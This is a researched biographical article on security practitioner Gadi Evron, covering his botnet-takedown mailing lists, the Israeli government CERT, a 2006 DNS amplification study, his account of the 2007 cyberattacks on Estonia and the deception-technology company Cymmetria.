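# Gadi Evron's career: botnet hunting, Estonia 2007, Cymmetria and Knostic

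## Botnet hunters and the Israeli government CERT, 1997 to 2006

Gadi Evron is an Israeli computer security practitioner. In the mid-2000s he organised volunteers who hunted botnets (networks of hijacked computers that obey one remote operator) and managed the Israeli government's computer emergency response team. He later wrote an account of the 2007 attacks on Estonia and founded Cymmetria, which sold decoy systems for detecting intruders, and Knostic, which works on AI security.

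The fullest dated outline of his career is his own professional profile, of which Stackforce's *Gadi Evron* is a copy. Its main entries are these:

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Information security officer and lead analyst, Unit 8200 (Israeli military signals intelligence) |
| 2004–2006 | Chief information security officer (CISO) of Tehila, the Israeli government's internet provider; head of the government CERT from 2005 |
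| 2006–2008 | Security evangelist, Beyond Security |
| 2007–2012 | Self-employed, working with the domain registry Afilias and the antivirus company AVG |
| 2009–2016 | Research fellow, Tel Aviv University |
| 2011–2013 | Lead, PwC's Cyber Security Center of Excellence |
| 2013–2023 | Chairman of IL-CERT, a volunteer group |
| 2014–2019 | Founder and chief executive, Cymmetria |
| 2020–2022 | Domain lead, Citi's Cyber Security Innovation Center |
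| 2022–2023 | CISO-in-residence, Team8 |
| 2023– | Founder and chief executive, Knostic |

The profile is more reliable for the order of events than for the months. Most of the early entries start in January, so they probably record only the year. In July 2004, when the profile already has him at Tehila, Evron signed *current leading bots used in drone armies* (Evron, 2004) as a senior security consultant at Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics. In March 2006, two months after his listed start at Beyond Security, *Mail List on the Trail of Botnet Bounty* (Naraine, 2006) still introduced him as the Finance Ministry's CERT manager. Evron's Dark Reading biography (*Gadi Evron*) also includes a vice-presidency at the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, which the profile omits.

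### How a botnet works

A computer emergency response team, or CERT, receives reports of security incidents and coordinates the response. Much of the job is knowing whom to call, because an attack often comes from a network in another country, through a machine whose owner is unaware of it, and the victim needs to reach someone there who will answer. Evron (2005), in *abuse & security issues > Israel*, recalled that in the mid-1990s Israel was one of the main sources of internet abuse and that outsiders had great trouble reaching anyone responsible.

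Botnets made the problem much larger. An eWEEK feature from autumn 2006, which Channel Insider also published, opens with a demonstration at the security company Sunbelt Software. Researchers let a worm infect a Windows PC, and within seconds the PC was scanning the network for other machines to infect. It then connected to a server for Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an old chat system organized into channels, and joined a channel to receive commands. The operator types a command into the channel on this command-and-control server, and every infected machine there runs it.

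The operator can use the machines to send spam, steal passwords or run a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers send so much traffic to one target that it can no longer serve its real users. In his July 2004 post, Evron called botnets "drone armies", his term for them at the time. He wrote that a single one could contain hundreds of thousands of machines and that over a thousand new variants of the malicious programs behind them appeared every month. He complained that antivirus companies publicised each new worm but almost ignored the drones. He argued that a worm did most of its spreading within hours or days, while drone infections were left undisturbed and accumulated.

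A botnet's infected PCs were in homes and offices all over the world, and nobody could clean them all, but they reported to one server, so the hunters targeted that server. Evron told Naraine that disabling it would make the whole botnet useless to its owner.

### The mailing lists

Evron's first group was Trojan Horses Research, or TH-Research, a closed mailing list about Trojan horses, programs that appear harmless but hide a malicious function. He dates it to 1997 in his biographies, including a recent one for the ISSA LA Security Summit. A quarrel that spilled onto public lists in January 2004 confirms only that it existed by then. Evron (2004) answered his critic publicly, removed him from the list, and published the rules. Members could vote to change almost anything, including the manager, but Evron ran the list alone and reported spending hours every day on its security and that of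 its members.

A year later, on 26 December 2004, Evron announced a mailing list specifically for botnets. He asked for recruits in *drone armies research and mitigation mailing list* (Evron, 2004), a post to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), where engineers from internet providers share information. He wanted antivirus researchers because they saw the malicious programs first and could analyse them, and network administrators because they could hunt for the servers and act against them. He also welcomed a few trusted IRC operators. Since he knew few people at NANOG, he had asked Paul Vixie, a veteran engineer of the internet's naming system, to help him vet the applicants.

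Vetting mattered because a botnet operator who got onto the list could have learned that his server was about to be shut down and moved it. Members reported new servers to one another as they found them and notified the hosting providers, which could disconnect the machines. If the bots looked up their server by a domain name, the company that managed the name could point it somewhere else.

The group also published a monthly summary. The one for January 2005, *drone armies C&C report* (Evron, 2005), listed the seven providers most often "plagued" with command-and-control servers, in order: The Planet, Yipes, Sago Networks, Korea Telecom, AT&T WorldNet, Staminus and Server4You. It also ranked the most common Trojan horses, headed by Korgobot, SpyBot and Optix Pro, and included an offer to establish "a trusted relationship" with any of the companies named. The summary gave no counts, so readers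 could not tell how many servers each provider had. The group was still reprinting the Trojan ranking in July, marked as unchanged, so it was of little use for tracking trends.

The method worked for at least one company, The Planet. In Evron's April 2005 *drone armies C&C report*, the group identified between 20 and 29 suspect servers on the company's network over time but found only one still active, and Evron credited the relationship they had built since. These are the group's own counts, but they are specific, and Evron published them to the network engineers best placed to dispute them.

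By the summer the survey had grown. Randal Vaughn, a professor of information systems at Baylor University in Texas, led the statistical work. For Evron's July 2005 *drone armies C&C report*, the group checked 3,629 suspect servers and found 920 open, spread over 276 networks. The open, closed and resetting servers add up to 4,428, well above the number surveyed, and the report has no explanation for the difference.

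Martin Hannigan (2005), an engineer at VeriSign, replied to that report on NANOG the same day: "Serious question. Is this self promotion of IL CERT?" He also remarked on how few Israeli networks appeared in the report. Evron answered that the service was "unrelated to the Israeli CERT, as stated", and that the people behind it were network operators, antivirus researchers and other vetted individuals (Borba, Morrow and Evron, 2005). Hannigan wrote the next morning that the message had carried the signature of the CERT's manager, and that the CERT's name seemed to be there to lend the report credibility.

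Hannigan had a point about the signature. Evron had signed as information security manager of Tehila in January and April, but in August he signed as "Israeli Government CERT Manager". The message distanced him from the government only with a standard disclaimer that the views were not necessarily the government's. Hannigan was less persuasive about the data. Hank Nussbacher (2005), whom Evron had named in January as a contact for the project, pointed out two Israeli providers in the list and attributed the low number to peer pressure on a private mailing list of Israeli providers. David Ulevitch (2005), of the domain-name service EveryDNS, added that everyone in the group had an employer.

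In the same exchange, someone objected that month-old data was worthless against botnets. Vixie (2005) replied that members saw the raw data in real time and that any network owner could ask for it. The public summaries were meant to expose servers still active a month after their hosts had received plenty of notices. He approvingly compared them to the "wall of sheep" at the DEF CON hacker conference, which displays the names of attendees who are careless with their passwords.

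In March 2006 Evron opened a public botnets list where anyone could report a server, though he told Naraine that most of the work would still happen on the vetted lists. The main source here for two other ventures from these years is the profile that Stackforce copied. Internet Security Operations and Intelligence (ISOI) was a series of closed workshops for vetted people from industry, government, police and universities. Cisco hosted the first, Microsoft the second, and the Estonian CERT the fifth. The Zeroday Emergency Response Team (ZERT) was a group of volunteers ready to write patches for flaws that attackers were exploiting and the software's maker could not fix in time.

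### Which Israeli CERT?

Evron's recent biographies say he "founded the Israeli CERT". Several bodies have had similar names, and Hannigan and others have confused them. In January 2006, Nussbacher (2006) explained on NANOG that "IL-CERT" was the CERT of Israel's universities and had no connection to the government or to Evron's postings.

The CERT that Evron managed in 2005 belonged to Tehila, a Finance Ministry project. In his March 2005 post, he wrote that it was responsible for the government's own address space. He also offered to put outsiders with a complaint in touch with the right person at an Israeli provider, and announced IL-ops, a group where those providers discussed security and spam. In *Deep inside the Finance Ministry's electric dungeon and security secrets*, Haner (2006) describes visiting Tehila for an Israeli newspaper that September. Every ministry reached the internet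 through 500 servers in a basement, and 17 computer science students kept watch around the clock. The CERT was still running, and Boaz Dolev, Tehila's director, said he would contact Israeli providers the following month about joining it. Evron claims in his profile that he built a platform Israeli providers used to handle hundreds of incidents a year. IL-ops and Nussbacher's remark about peer pressure show that a forum existed, but the number of incidents is Evron's own claim. Dolev's plan suggests that the providers had not yet joined the CERT.

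The later IL-CERT was a volunteer organisation that Evron founded and chaired. *Israeli volunteers ready their cyber defences as Anonymous affiliates attack* (Computer Weekly, 2016) dates its founding to 2011, while his profile lists him as chairman from 2013. Both could be right, because 2013 was the first year of OpIsrael, a campaign in which hackers using the Anonymous label attack Israeli websites every 7 April. Monitoring OpIsrael became the group's best-known work. Computer Weekly counted the 2016 watch as the fourth, while Evron told The Jerusalem Post (*Experts*) that year that it was "our third year here", which may refer only to the room.

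The room was in the Tel Aviv offices of Ernst & Young. Dozens of volunteers from start-ups, universities and security companies collected reports from the public, sorted real attacks from boasts, and passed what they learned to organisations that needed it. They worked alongside the prime minister's cyber staff, the Shin Bet security service and the army, but could give victims only what Computer Weekly called cyber first aid. In 2016, which Evron thought was a quiet year, they saw defaced websites, stolen databases and a brief attack on a bank's site.

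The national CERT that the Israeli state later set up, and now runs through its National Cyber Directorate, is a separate institution. Evron's profile lists no post there. Older biographies distinguish the CERTs more clearly than newer ones. Dark Reading describes him as chairman of the Israeli CERT and, separately, founder of the Israeli Government CERT. The World Economic Forum (*Gadi Evron*) calls the volunteer group the "Israeli Civilian CERT".

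The same recent biography for the ISSA LA Security Summit lists him as a former CISO of the "Israeli National Digital Authority". No such body existed when he worked for the government. According to the State Comptroller of Israel (2024), the National Digital Agency dates from 2021, when the government merged its ICT Authority with another office. Evron was at Citi that year. The ICT Authority had absorbed the e-government unit in 2012, according to the unit's own description at The DropTimes (*cio.gov.il*). That unit began in 1997 under the Finance Ministry's accountant general. A research paper for the Knesset (2009), Israel's parliament, gives the same year and office for the founding of Tehila. The title is therefore almost certainly his old Tehila post under the name of its successor, and the older wording in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Gadi Evron*, CISO at the government's internet provider,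 is accurate.

### The DNS amplification paper

Evron's main technical publication of this period, *DNS Amplification Attacks* (Vaughn and Evron, 2006), came from the same circle. The preliminary study, released on 17 March 2006, examined a kind of DDoS attack that had hit several networks since October 2005.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names, such as those of websites, into numeric addresses. A recursive name server looks up an address for a user by querying other servers in turn until it gets the answer. It should serve only its own users, but in 2006 many were open resolvers, which answer queries from anyone. DNS queries also normally travel by UDP, a protocol with no opening handshake, so the server cannot check that the sender's address is genuine.

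An attacker first stored a text record of about 4,000 bytes under a domain name. His bots then sent short queries for that name to thousands of open resolvers, giving the victim's address as the sender's address, so the resolvers sent their long answers to the victim. The attacker could also have the resolvers cache the record for 24 hours so that they did not need to keep fetching it from its source.

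The gain is the size of the answer divided by the size of the question. Under the original DNS rules a UDP answer could not exceed 512 bytes, so a 60-byte query gained at most 512/60, or about 8.5. An extension to the protocol, EDNS, lets the asker announce that it can accept far larger answers, and 4,000/60 is about 67. Vaughn and Evron also worked out a case in which the resolver returns two smaller records as well, of 122 and 222 bytes, and put the factor at 73. (Their total of 4,320 bytes is a slip. The parts add up to 4,344, which gives a little over 72.)

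Real attacks fell well short of this. In one capture, the victim received 8,707 packets from 7,207 addresses in 2.44 seconds, about 28 megabits per second. The average packet was 979 bytes, about 16 times the size of a query, and Vaughn and Evron put the effective amplification factor between 16 and 19. Packets collided and got lost, and many of the servers returned only a short reply because they did not support EDNS or refused the request. The estimate is rough because it treats each packet as a whole answer, while a 4,000-byte answer arrives in three pieces.

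Even so, one connection with an upload speed of 1 to 2 megabits per second could send the roughly 2,950 queries a second needed to produce those 28 megabits. The captures came from attacks with a reported volume of 2.8 gigabits per second, a hundred times as much. Sharktech, one of the networks under attack, reported peaks of 10 gigabits per second and as many as 140,000 name servers. A single machine was unlikely to be the source of attacks that large, and Vaughn and Evron thought a botnet highly likely.

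ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain-name system, independently described the same mechanism that month in *DNS Distributed Denial of Service (DDoS) Attacks* (2006), after attacks in early February on the servers of a top-level domain. During one 14-minute attack, each of the operator's three carriers measured more than 2.5 gigabits of traffic per second. ICANN's committee urged providers to discard packets with forged sender addresses at the edge of their networks, and server operators to accept queries only from trusted sources. Vaughn and Evron reported wide support for the same steps.

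In his ISSA LA biography, Evron calls the paper he wrote with Vaughn "the first paper on DNS DDoS Amplification Attacks". Its contribution is real but narrower than that. Vaughn and Evron believed they were the first to document the form of the attack that uses EDNS to get much larger answers. They cite a 1999 bulletin on denial of service through DNS and a 2002 warning that anticipated the attack they studied, and they note that attackers had exploited the 8.5-fold effect for some time.

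### "Useless"

By the summer of 2006, Evron had lost faith in taking down botnets' command-and-control servers. At the end of July, Evron (2006) gave his reasons on NANOG in *mitigating botnet C&Cs has become useless* and asked the engineers there to test them. He wrote that when a provider removed a server, the operator recreated it at once on another machine, at the same company or elsewhere. Many botnets had a second control channel in reserve. Others moved their server between addresses so quickly that reports were soon out of date. Some were divided into cells, so losing one server exposed little of the rest. He acknowledged that the takedowns had got providers to cooperate and shown which of them responded to complaints. Danny McPherson replied that providers mostly reacted to one incident after another and that removing bots was at least something they understood and could do, and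 he asked what the near-term alternative was.

Evron, by then at Beyond Security, repeated the verdict in that autumn's eWEEK feature. He said the volunteers had held back the tide, but "for the most part, it's been useless". Joe Stewart, a researcher at the security company SecureWorks, agreed that chasing the servers had become futile.

The group's own figures support his view. In the July 2005 survey, 920 of the 4,464 servers the volunteers had ever recorded were open. ISOTF's *Drone Armies C&C Report* (2006), published on 13 October 2006 under the names of Vaughn and Evron, reported 872 open out of 13,113. The volunteers had added around 600 servers a month for fourteen months, and about as many were open as before. Some of the growth may come from better detection, and "open" means only that a machine accepted a connection, but it is hard to see progress in these figures.

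The takedowns may have done harm as well as wasted effort. When the public list opened in March, Roger Thompson, an antivirus researcher who ran Exploit Prevention Labs in Atlanta, told Naraine that the hunters might be shutting down only the servers that were easy to find, and so breeding operators who were "more cunning". In July Evron conceded much the same, writing that the defenders had taught the criminals their business by concentrating on takedowns. Vixie, who had helped him from the start, replied that he wished the value of the activity were zero, but that it was negative.

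## The 2007 attacks on Estonia and Evron's account of them

Botnets and a crowd of ordinary internet users attacked Estonian websites in 2007, nine months after Evron had dismissed takedowns. Estonia had 1.3 million people and did almost all its banking, and some of its voting, online. Evron went to Tallinn to help. Over the next three years he published several accounts of the attacks, which sometimes differ on how bad the situation was.

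### From the statue to the servers

The dispute was over the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war memorial in the centre of Tallinn. It stood for occupation to most Estonians and for the victory over Nazi Germany to much of the Russian-speaking minority. The timeline in *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study by the NATO-accredited research centre StratCom COE, starts on 10 January 2007, when the government announced that it would move the statue. On 3 April Sergei Ivanov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, urged Russians to boycott Estonian goods. Workers began digging around the memorial on 26 April, and riots and looting broke out that evening. The authorities had the streets under control within hours, according to *Personal control of privacy and data*, but the dispute had spread to the internet.

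Evron's main published account, "Battling Botnets and Online Mobs", appeared in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs in 2008. He put the first attacks at 10 p.m. on 26 April, while most other chronologies begin on the 27th. The early targets were the president, parliament, the police, political parties and the big news sites. A more skilful wave began on 4 May and also hit the banks. Traffic peaked on 9 May, when Russia celebrates victory in the Second World War, and the two largest banks, Hansabank and SEB, were attacked again on 15 May. The attacks stopped on 18 or 19 May. In *Analysis of the 2007 Cyber Attacks against Estonia*, Ottis (2008) counted 22 days of attacks, which fits 27 April to 18 May.

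### Pings and botnets

People on Russian-language forums and blogs posted simple instructions for aiming ping commands at Estonian addresses, and readers ran them at home. Ping checks that a machine is reachable by sending it a small packet, and the machine sends one back. One person doing this is harmless, but thousands doing it together can fill the target's connection. Evron told the blog A Fistful of Euros, in an interview excerpted in Global Voices' *Russia, Estonia* (2007), that many of the attacks came from such home users and not from a botnet. The Estonians called it a riot, and Evron adopted the term.

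The botnets at first attacked from abroad. Evron wrote in the 2008 article that once the Estonians blocked that traffic, the attackers turned to compromised computers inside Estonia, which no filter at the country's edge could stop. Some attackers could also do more than send large volumes of traffic. On 4 May they crashed two routers, one belonging to the government and one to the telecoms company Elion, with a type of packet nobody recognised, according to *Estonia's Cyber Attacks* (US Embassy in Tallinn, 2007), a secret cable from that June that later leaked. In *A socio-psychological analysis of the first internet war (Estonia)* (Evron, 2010), a post to NANOG, Evron wrote that spammers and professionals joined in with better tools after everyone else had started pinging.

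Nobody knows how much of the traffic the crowd produced. InternetNews' *Estonia Under Russian Cyber Attack?* reported that Jose Nazario of Arbor Networks, a company that monitors traffic for internet providers, counted 128 separate attacks in about two weeks. Most were floods of ICMP packets, the kind that ping sends. Many lasted under an hour, and some more than ten. The crowd Evron described would produce this pattern, but bots can send pings too, and Nazario was convinced that more than one botnet was responsible. Arbor could see where the packets were going much better than where they came from. Estonia had no national network of sensors, and the embassy reported that the government and the CERT had no hard data on the number of machines involved. StratCom COE's figure of one to two million bots is therefore little better than a guess.

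### The defence

The Estonian CERT, under Hillar Aarelaid, had two full-time staff. Aarelaid could also call on some 200 programmers and security experts from the online voting project for that March's national election to keep watch around the clock. The CERT ran a chat room for the defenders and sent abuse reports to the foreign providers whose networks housed the attacking machines. CERTs in other countries helped get those providers to respond. Jaan Priisalu, who managed IT risk at Hansabank, told the embassy that the core group was about ten people in government and business who had known and trusted one another for years. Evron had spent a decade building mailing lists based on the same kind of trust.

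The attackers also revealed their plans. Within a day of the first attacks, forum users were naming targets and linking to tools, and Estonians who read the forums learned the dates and exact hours of coming attacks. With this warning, the defenders spent heavily on equipment in the week before they expected the worst attacks, according to Merike Kaeo, a network engineer of Estonian descent who was in Tallinn at the time and wrote in the NANOG thread that Woodcock (2007) began. RIPE, the European network operators' forum, happened to be meeting in Tallinn at the peak of the attacks, so several foreign specialists were on hand.

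At first the Estonians blocked attacking addresses one by one. Lieutenant Colonel Broderick, an American officer whom the embassy had asked for help, compared this to whack-a-mole. The volume soon became too great for this method, and the CERT, Elion and the government's own unit switched to broad filters on incoming traffic. As a result, bank customers abroad could no longer reach their accounts.

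Evron pointed out in the article that the CERT could give advice but had no authority to enforce it. Ministries used different internet providers with different security procedures, which slowed them down in the first days. Many small companies, schools and charities lacked the expertise and bandwidth to cope. Broderick thought that Estonia's formal procedures had failed completely and that personal contacts had taken their place. Nobody kept an official log of decisions. Aarelaid explained that his people could not respond to the attacks and take minutes at the same time. The embassy doubted this because he had also said that none of them worked overtime.

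Kaeo wrote that nothing the defenders had marked in advance as important was down for more than an hour. But Nazario, in IT Pro's *DDoS attacks on Estonia "not from Kremlin"*, said the sites of parliament and several ministries were unavailable for hours at a time. According to the embassy, Hansabank repelled every attack, while StratCom COE reports that the online services of the two biggest banks were offline for 45 to 90 minutes. The outage is more likely, because the embassy's information came from the bank's own risk manager. Evron later said that some banks were down for two hours and that others still could not process credit cards a month afterwards.

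### Evron's part and the missing post-mortem

On 23 May 2007 Evron wrote to NANOG after six hours of drinking beer with the Estonians who had been fighting the attacks for three weeks. He said he had been sitting with them "for the past week", which puts his arrival at around 16 May, two or three days before the attacks ended. His later statement that he was in Estonia when the attacks occurred is true, but he saw only the end of them, so his account of the first night and the peak must come largely from the people he met there.

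In the same thread, Evron called his own contributions secondary. In *An account of the Estonian Internet War* (Evron, 2008), he named the heroes as Aarelaid, Aarelaid's colleague Aivar Jaakson, and the security staff of the Estonian providers and banks. He wrote that he had come to help and had only delivered the account.

He delivered it first in the United States, at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in August 2007. That month he also published *Estonian Cyber-War Highlights Civilian Vulnerabilities* (Evron, 2007) in eWEEK, whose editors introduced it as "a postmortem". The post-mortem mentioned in his biographies is a different document, written for the Estonian CERT. In May 2007 he told NANOG that he had promised the CERT a technical analysis but kept getting stuck on questions of strategy. By August he had written the post-mortem, according to the programme entry for his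 DEF CON talk, *Estonia* (Evron, 2007). A year after the attacks he said that it contained recommendations, was separate from the Georgetown article and was "not yet public". It seems never to have been made public.

Evron has consistently described the document as his own work, and neither he nor the conference programme mentions a co-author. It is less clear whether anyone commissioned it. The Baltic Times' *Cyber attacks not the work of the Kremlin* (2007) describes him as compiling a report for "the Tallinn government", but Evron himself always named the CERT as the recipient, and a promise made in Tallinn could as easily have been an offer as a commission. The document was not the state's official inquiry, as Estonia's Ministry of Defence was preparing its own report for the government, due at the end of June. Since nobody had kept a log, both reports must have relied heavily on memory.

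### Who was behind it

Estonian ministers blamed Moscow within days. Foreign minister Urmas Paet said on 1 May that investigators had traced attacks to computers in Russian government agencies, including the president's administration. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied that addresses can be fake. Even a genuine address proves little in a botnet attack, and StratCom COE thinks the Russian government's computers were most likely hijacked like the rest. President Toomas Hendrik Ilves had a better argument, which was that the attacks stopped at exactly midnight because, the CERT told him, someone had paid for them only until then. This is evidence that the botnets were rented, but it doesn't show who rented them.

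Evron's position on who was responsible changed. In August 2007, according to The Baltic Times, he said that Russian individuals had carried out the attacks with help from skilled bloggers, and that the attacks did not come directly from the Russian government. In the 2008 article he wrote only that nobody could confirm the government's involvement. In May 2008 he refused to give an opinion any more, and said he could prove only that somebody, either a loose group or an organisation, had organised the attacks. This last view is more defensible, because the evidence neither proves nor rules out the Kremlin's involvement.

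In *Authoritatively Who Was Behind the Estonian Attacks* (Dark Reading, 2009), Evron reviewed the other candidates. Sergei Markov, a member of the Russian parliament, had said that his assistant did it, which Evron took for a joke. Konstantin Goloskokov, an activist in the pro-Kremlin youth movement Nashi, had just claimed to have launched the attacks, but in May 2007 he had claimed only to have taken part. An Estonian court had convicted a student, whom the press then portrayed as the mastermind. Evron thought the crowd was too large for any one group to control. He ended by offering a theory, which he labelled unfounded, that the KGB was responsible.

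In his 2008 article, Evron argued that home computers should count as critical infrastructure. Bots inside a country can get round a blockade of foreign traffic, so the security of a family's PC affects whether the country's banks stay online. He did not have a good answer to who would secure these computers. In eWEEK he had asked whether governments should make providers and banks cooperate on security, and who would be accountable for the risk, but he left both questions open. He also argued that every state needs a CERT able to coordinate the police and industry. Estonia had managed with ten people who trusted one another, which a larger country could hardly count on.

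### The psychology of the crowd

Evron wrote on NANOG in 2010 that he had seen things in Estonia that he did not understand at the time. He took them to two social psychologists, Rosanna Guadagno of the University of Alabama and Robert Cialdini of Arizona State University. The three wrote *Storming the Servers* (Guadagno, Cialdini and Evron, 2010), a seven-page paper in a cyberpsychology journal.

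CircleID's *First Internet War from a Social Psychological Perspective* (2010) lists the parts of their explanation from the abstract. Russian speakers felt the removal of the statue as a loss. They belonged to a group with a grievance and took part from home, where relative anonymity weakened the usual restraints. As more of them posted that they had joined in and urged others to follow, attacking Estonia came to seem normal. The instructions then spread by contagion, which the three compared to the Dutch tulip craze, according to The Register's *Online anonymity fueled 'Web War' on Estonia* (2010).

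The authors reconstructed the events and applied principles that psychologists had established elsewhere. The abstract mentions no interviews with participants, no experiment and no count of forum posts, so the explanation is plausible but untested. Social validation and contagion fit how quickly the instructions spread, and comparing the times of the posts with the growth of the traffic could test them. Anonymity fits at least one participant less well, because Goloskokov told a Russian news agency under his own name, during the attacks, that he had taken part.

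The paper also contains Evron's strongest claim about the damage, that the attacks had incapacitated a nation's online infrastructure for several days. He and his co-authors called them "Web War One" for that reason. Two years earlier, Evron had written that the banks' actual downtime was of no consequence and that people in the street learned of some problems only from the press. The earlier description is closer to what Kaeo saw and to what Estonian officials told the embassy, that the network was never in serious danger of a shutdown.

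### Was it a war?

Evron used the phrase "Internet war" in the title of the Georgetown article, but he usually qualified it. The DEF CON programme put quotation marks around "first". In eWEEK he wrote that the incident was "not the first of its kind" and that he had seen similar attacks daily at the Israeli government's internet provider. He thought it was new, at this scale, for the population to take part in the attacks and not only groups of hackers. He also stressed that energy and transport were not among the targets, which were internet providers, banks and the online press.

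There is still a case for the label. The attackers targeted an entire state's institutions for three weeks over its political quarrel with a neighbour, and some adapted as the defence did. StratCom COE cites reports that botnets reduced their attack rate when countermeasures began to work. Governments also treated the attacks as a security threat. NATO approved its first policy on cyber defence in January 2008, and Estonia adopted a national cyber security strategy that May. Evron argued that an event with such effects on politicians deserved a proper account, whatever had actually happened.

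The word "first" is the easier part of the description to dispute. In the NANOG thread of May 2007, Sean Donelan recalled months of successful attacks between Indian and Pakistani hackers, and others mentioned the Balkan conflicts of the 1990s and fights between Israeli and Hamas supporters. Nazario (2008) also wrote in *Political DDoS* that the Estonian attacks were not the first with political motives.

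The traffic was not exceptional either. Kaeo saw it spike to 4 million packets per second on a monitoring station. Danny McPherson of Arbor replied with figures from about 40 internet providers over some 250 days. Single providers had recorded 82 attacks above 4 million packets per second, on 33 different days. These were a tiny share of roughly 142,000 attacks, so 4 million was a lot, as McPherson said, but not unheard of. Arbor's own peak for Estonia was 90 megabits per second. The two figures cannot describe the same traffic, because 4 million packets of even 64 bytes each come to about 2 gigabits per second. Kaeo's figure was for traffic coming into Estonian providers, and Arbor's was presumably for a single attack seen from outside. For comparison, Nazario (2009), in *Measuring Global Denial of Service Attacks*, put the largest attacks of 2007 at about 25 gigabits per second. A smaller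 attack can still do serious harm in a small country, which has less capacity to absorb it.

Some Estonians thought the attacks had been exaggerated. Viktor Larionov, who worked in IT there, told Evron in 2008 that his bank and his card had worked throughout and that he had noticed no increase in attacks on his company's servers. He called the "cyber-war" a bluff built on a few DDoS attacks and sleeping administrators. Evron conceded that the attacks were very small compared with earlier ones. Larionov's experience doesn't show that the government's sites were fine, but it fits Evron's remark about people learning of the trouble from the press.

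The political scientist Thomas Rid made the best-known argument against the word "war" in "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" (2012). He took his criteria from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist whom Evron had thought of rereading when he got stuck on the post-mortem. An act of war must be at least potentially violent, be a means of forcing an opponent to do something, and serve a political purpose for which someone takes responsibility. The Estonian attacks injured nobody and came with no stated demand, and Ottis noted that no organisation had claimed them more than six months later. By this test the attacks were a riot, as Evron said, though with some paid help. When Andrew Wallace objected to the word "war" on NANOG in 2010, another subscriber replied that it could be replaced with "incident" throughout the psychology paper without losing anything.

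Later analyses from NATO-accredited centres put more weight on the state's role. Ottis, writing for the cyber defence centre in Tallinn, saw direct and indirect signs of state support for an "information operation", meaning the use of information technology to affect an opponent's decisions. He rejected the view that the attacks were purely a grass-roots protest, though he said he did not aim to implicate any particular organisation. His mostly circumstantial evidence was the simultaneous political and economic pressure on Estonia and the political messages in the attack traffic. StratCom COE goes further and considers a coordinated act of hostility very likely, citing the severed rail links, the cancelled orders and Russia's refusal to help the investigation. These show that Moscow wanted to punish Estonia and was content to see others do so, but not that it directed the botnets. The centre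 weakens its case by saying that the coordination would have required military assets, after finding no sign of them in the open literature. It also repeats a cost estimate in the billions of euros, which is hard to believe when the only bank loss The Register reported was $1 million.

*Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)*, De Tomas Colatin's entry in the Tallinn centre's online legal toolkit, links the attacks to a scenario in which a state investigates and responds to cyber operations against private actors on its territory.

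## Cymmetria and deception technology, 2014 to 2019

After Estonia, Evron spent seven years in consulting, research and corporate security. According to the profile that Stackforce copied, he studied registration data at Afilias to find fraudulent domains and helped clear the .info registry of domains whose addresses changed constantly, one of the tricks that had defeated the botnet hunters. He advised AVG on new threats and coordinated research on information warfare at Tel Aviv University. At PwC's Cyber Security Center of Excellence, he developed assessments meant to show clients which threats to spend money on first. He also worked on cybersecurity strategy at Kaspersky Lab, according to the World Economic Forum biography. That post is undated but probably came between PwC and July 2014, when he founded Cymmetria.

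### Rocket Kitten

On 27 December 2014, Evron and the malware analyst Tillmann Werner spoke at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. According to the programme entry, Chaos Computer Club's *Rocket Kitten* (2014), their talk covered espionage campaigns that year that used a commercial attack tool.

The attackers had emailed plausible Excel files to targets in Israel and Western Europe. Ullrich (2014) explained in *Rocket Kitten* that a macro (a small program inside the spreadsheet) unpacked and ran a backdoor that gave them control of the computer. The backdoor came from Core Impact, a product that companies buy to test their defences. Antivirus programs missed it even though the product was common. Ullrich estimated that the software for such an attack cost well under $100,000.

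The Israeli company ClearSky published research on the Rocket Kitten malware that September, according to Pernet and Sela's *The Spy Kittens Are Back*, a 2015 follow-up by Trend Micro and ClearSky. Evron and Werner then reported more attacks with the same malware and argued that it pointed strongly to a state. Evron's profile nevertheless credits him with exposing Rocket Kitten, which it labels Iranian, "for the first time". By mid-2015 ClearSky knew of 550 targets, mostly in the Middle East and including Iranians living abroad. Pernet and Sela were sure that the motive was espionage, but wrote that no evidence could support an attribution. One victim on their timeline had reported the attack to IL-CERT, Evron's volunteer group.

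### How a planted password exposes an intruder

Deception technology can catch an attack like this without recognising the malware, because it relies on the intruder's need to explore. Suppose an accountant opens one of the Excel files. The attacker now controls her computer, but the data he wants is on a server elsewhere in the company. To reach it, he searches her machine for saved passwords, browser cookies and links to shared folders, which he can use to move to the other machines she uses. Security people call this lateral movement.

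The company has planted false leads among the real ones, including a username and password for what looks like a finance server. The server is a working computer with a real operating system, but nobody uses it for business. When the attacker logs in, the server raises an alarm. The accountant has no reason to log in, since her work doesn't involve that server.

In its product, MazeRunner, Cymmetria called the planted data "breadcrumbs" and the fake servers "decoys". In *New APT Targets Thousands of Organizations in Southeast Asia* (Kerner, 2016), Evron said that a "campaign" joined them into a story the attacker would believe. A server that makes sense in a bank may look odd in a factory. Cymmetria therefore based its campaigns on the customer's type of business, which it said also made them much cheaper to set up (Dark Reading, *Cymmetria Adds $9 Million In Funding*, 2015).

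Evron sold Cymmetria mainly on the promise of fewer alarms. In Y Combinator's *Cymmetria (YC S15) uses virtual machines to decoy and detect hackers*, he contrasted the thousands of alerts that other products produced each day with Cymmetria's "one critical alert". Only Cymmetria's own software should run on a decoy, so any other activity there was suspicious. His promise of "no false positives" was slightly overstated, because an administrator scanning the network can also reach a decoy by accident, though such cases are rare and easy to check.

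The alarm alerts the defender to an intruder. If each computer holds different breadcrumbs, it also shows which computer the intruder came from. The decoy then records the intruder's commands and keeps copies of any tools he installs, so the defender can look for them on other machines. In Business Insider's *An Israeli startup is using the ancient art of military deception*, Evron said that states had the most to lose from having their tools captured. He said Stuxnet, the US-Israeli cyberattack on Iran, contained 12-year-old code, and that antivirus companies could have made all of it useless once they had a copy.

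That threat works best against attackers who write their own tools. The Rocket Kitten group had bought or stolen its most advanced tool, and Pernet and Sela found that publicity had not reduced the group's activity.

### Recognising the decoy

Security researchers had used honeypots, machines set up for attackers to break into, long before Cymmetria. *Patchwork* (Ullrich, 2016) explained that researchers usually placed deliberately vulnerable systems on unprotected networks and studied whatever attacked them. Commercial deception products instead place systems with no special weaknesses inside a company's network and leave a trail for attackers to follow to them.

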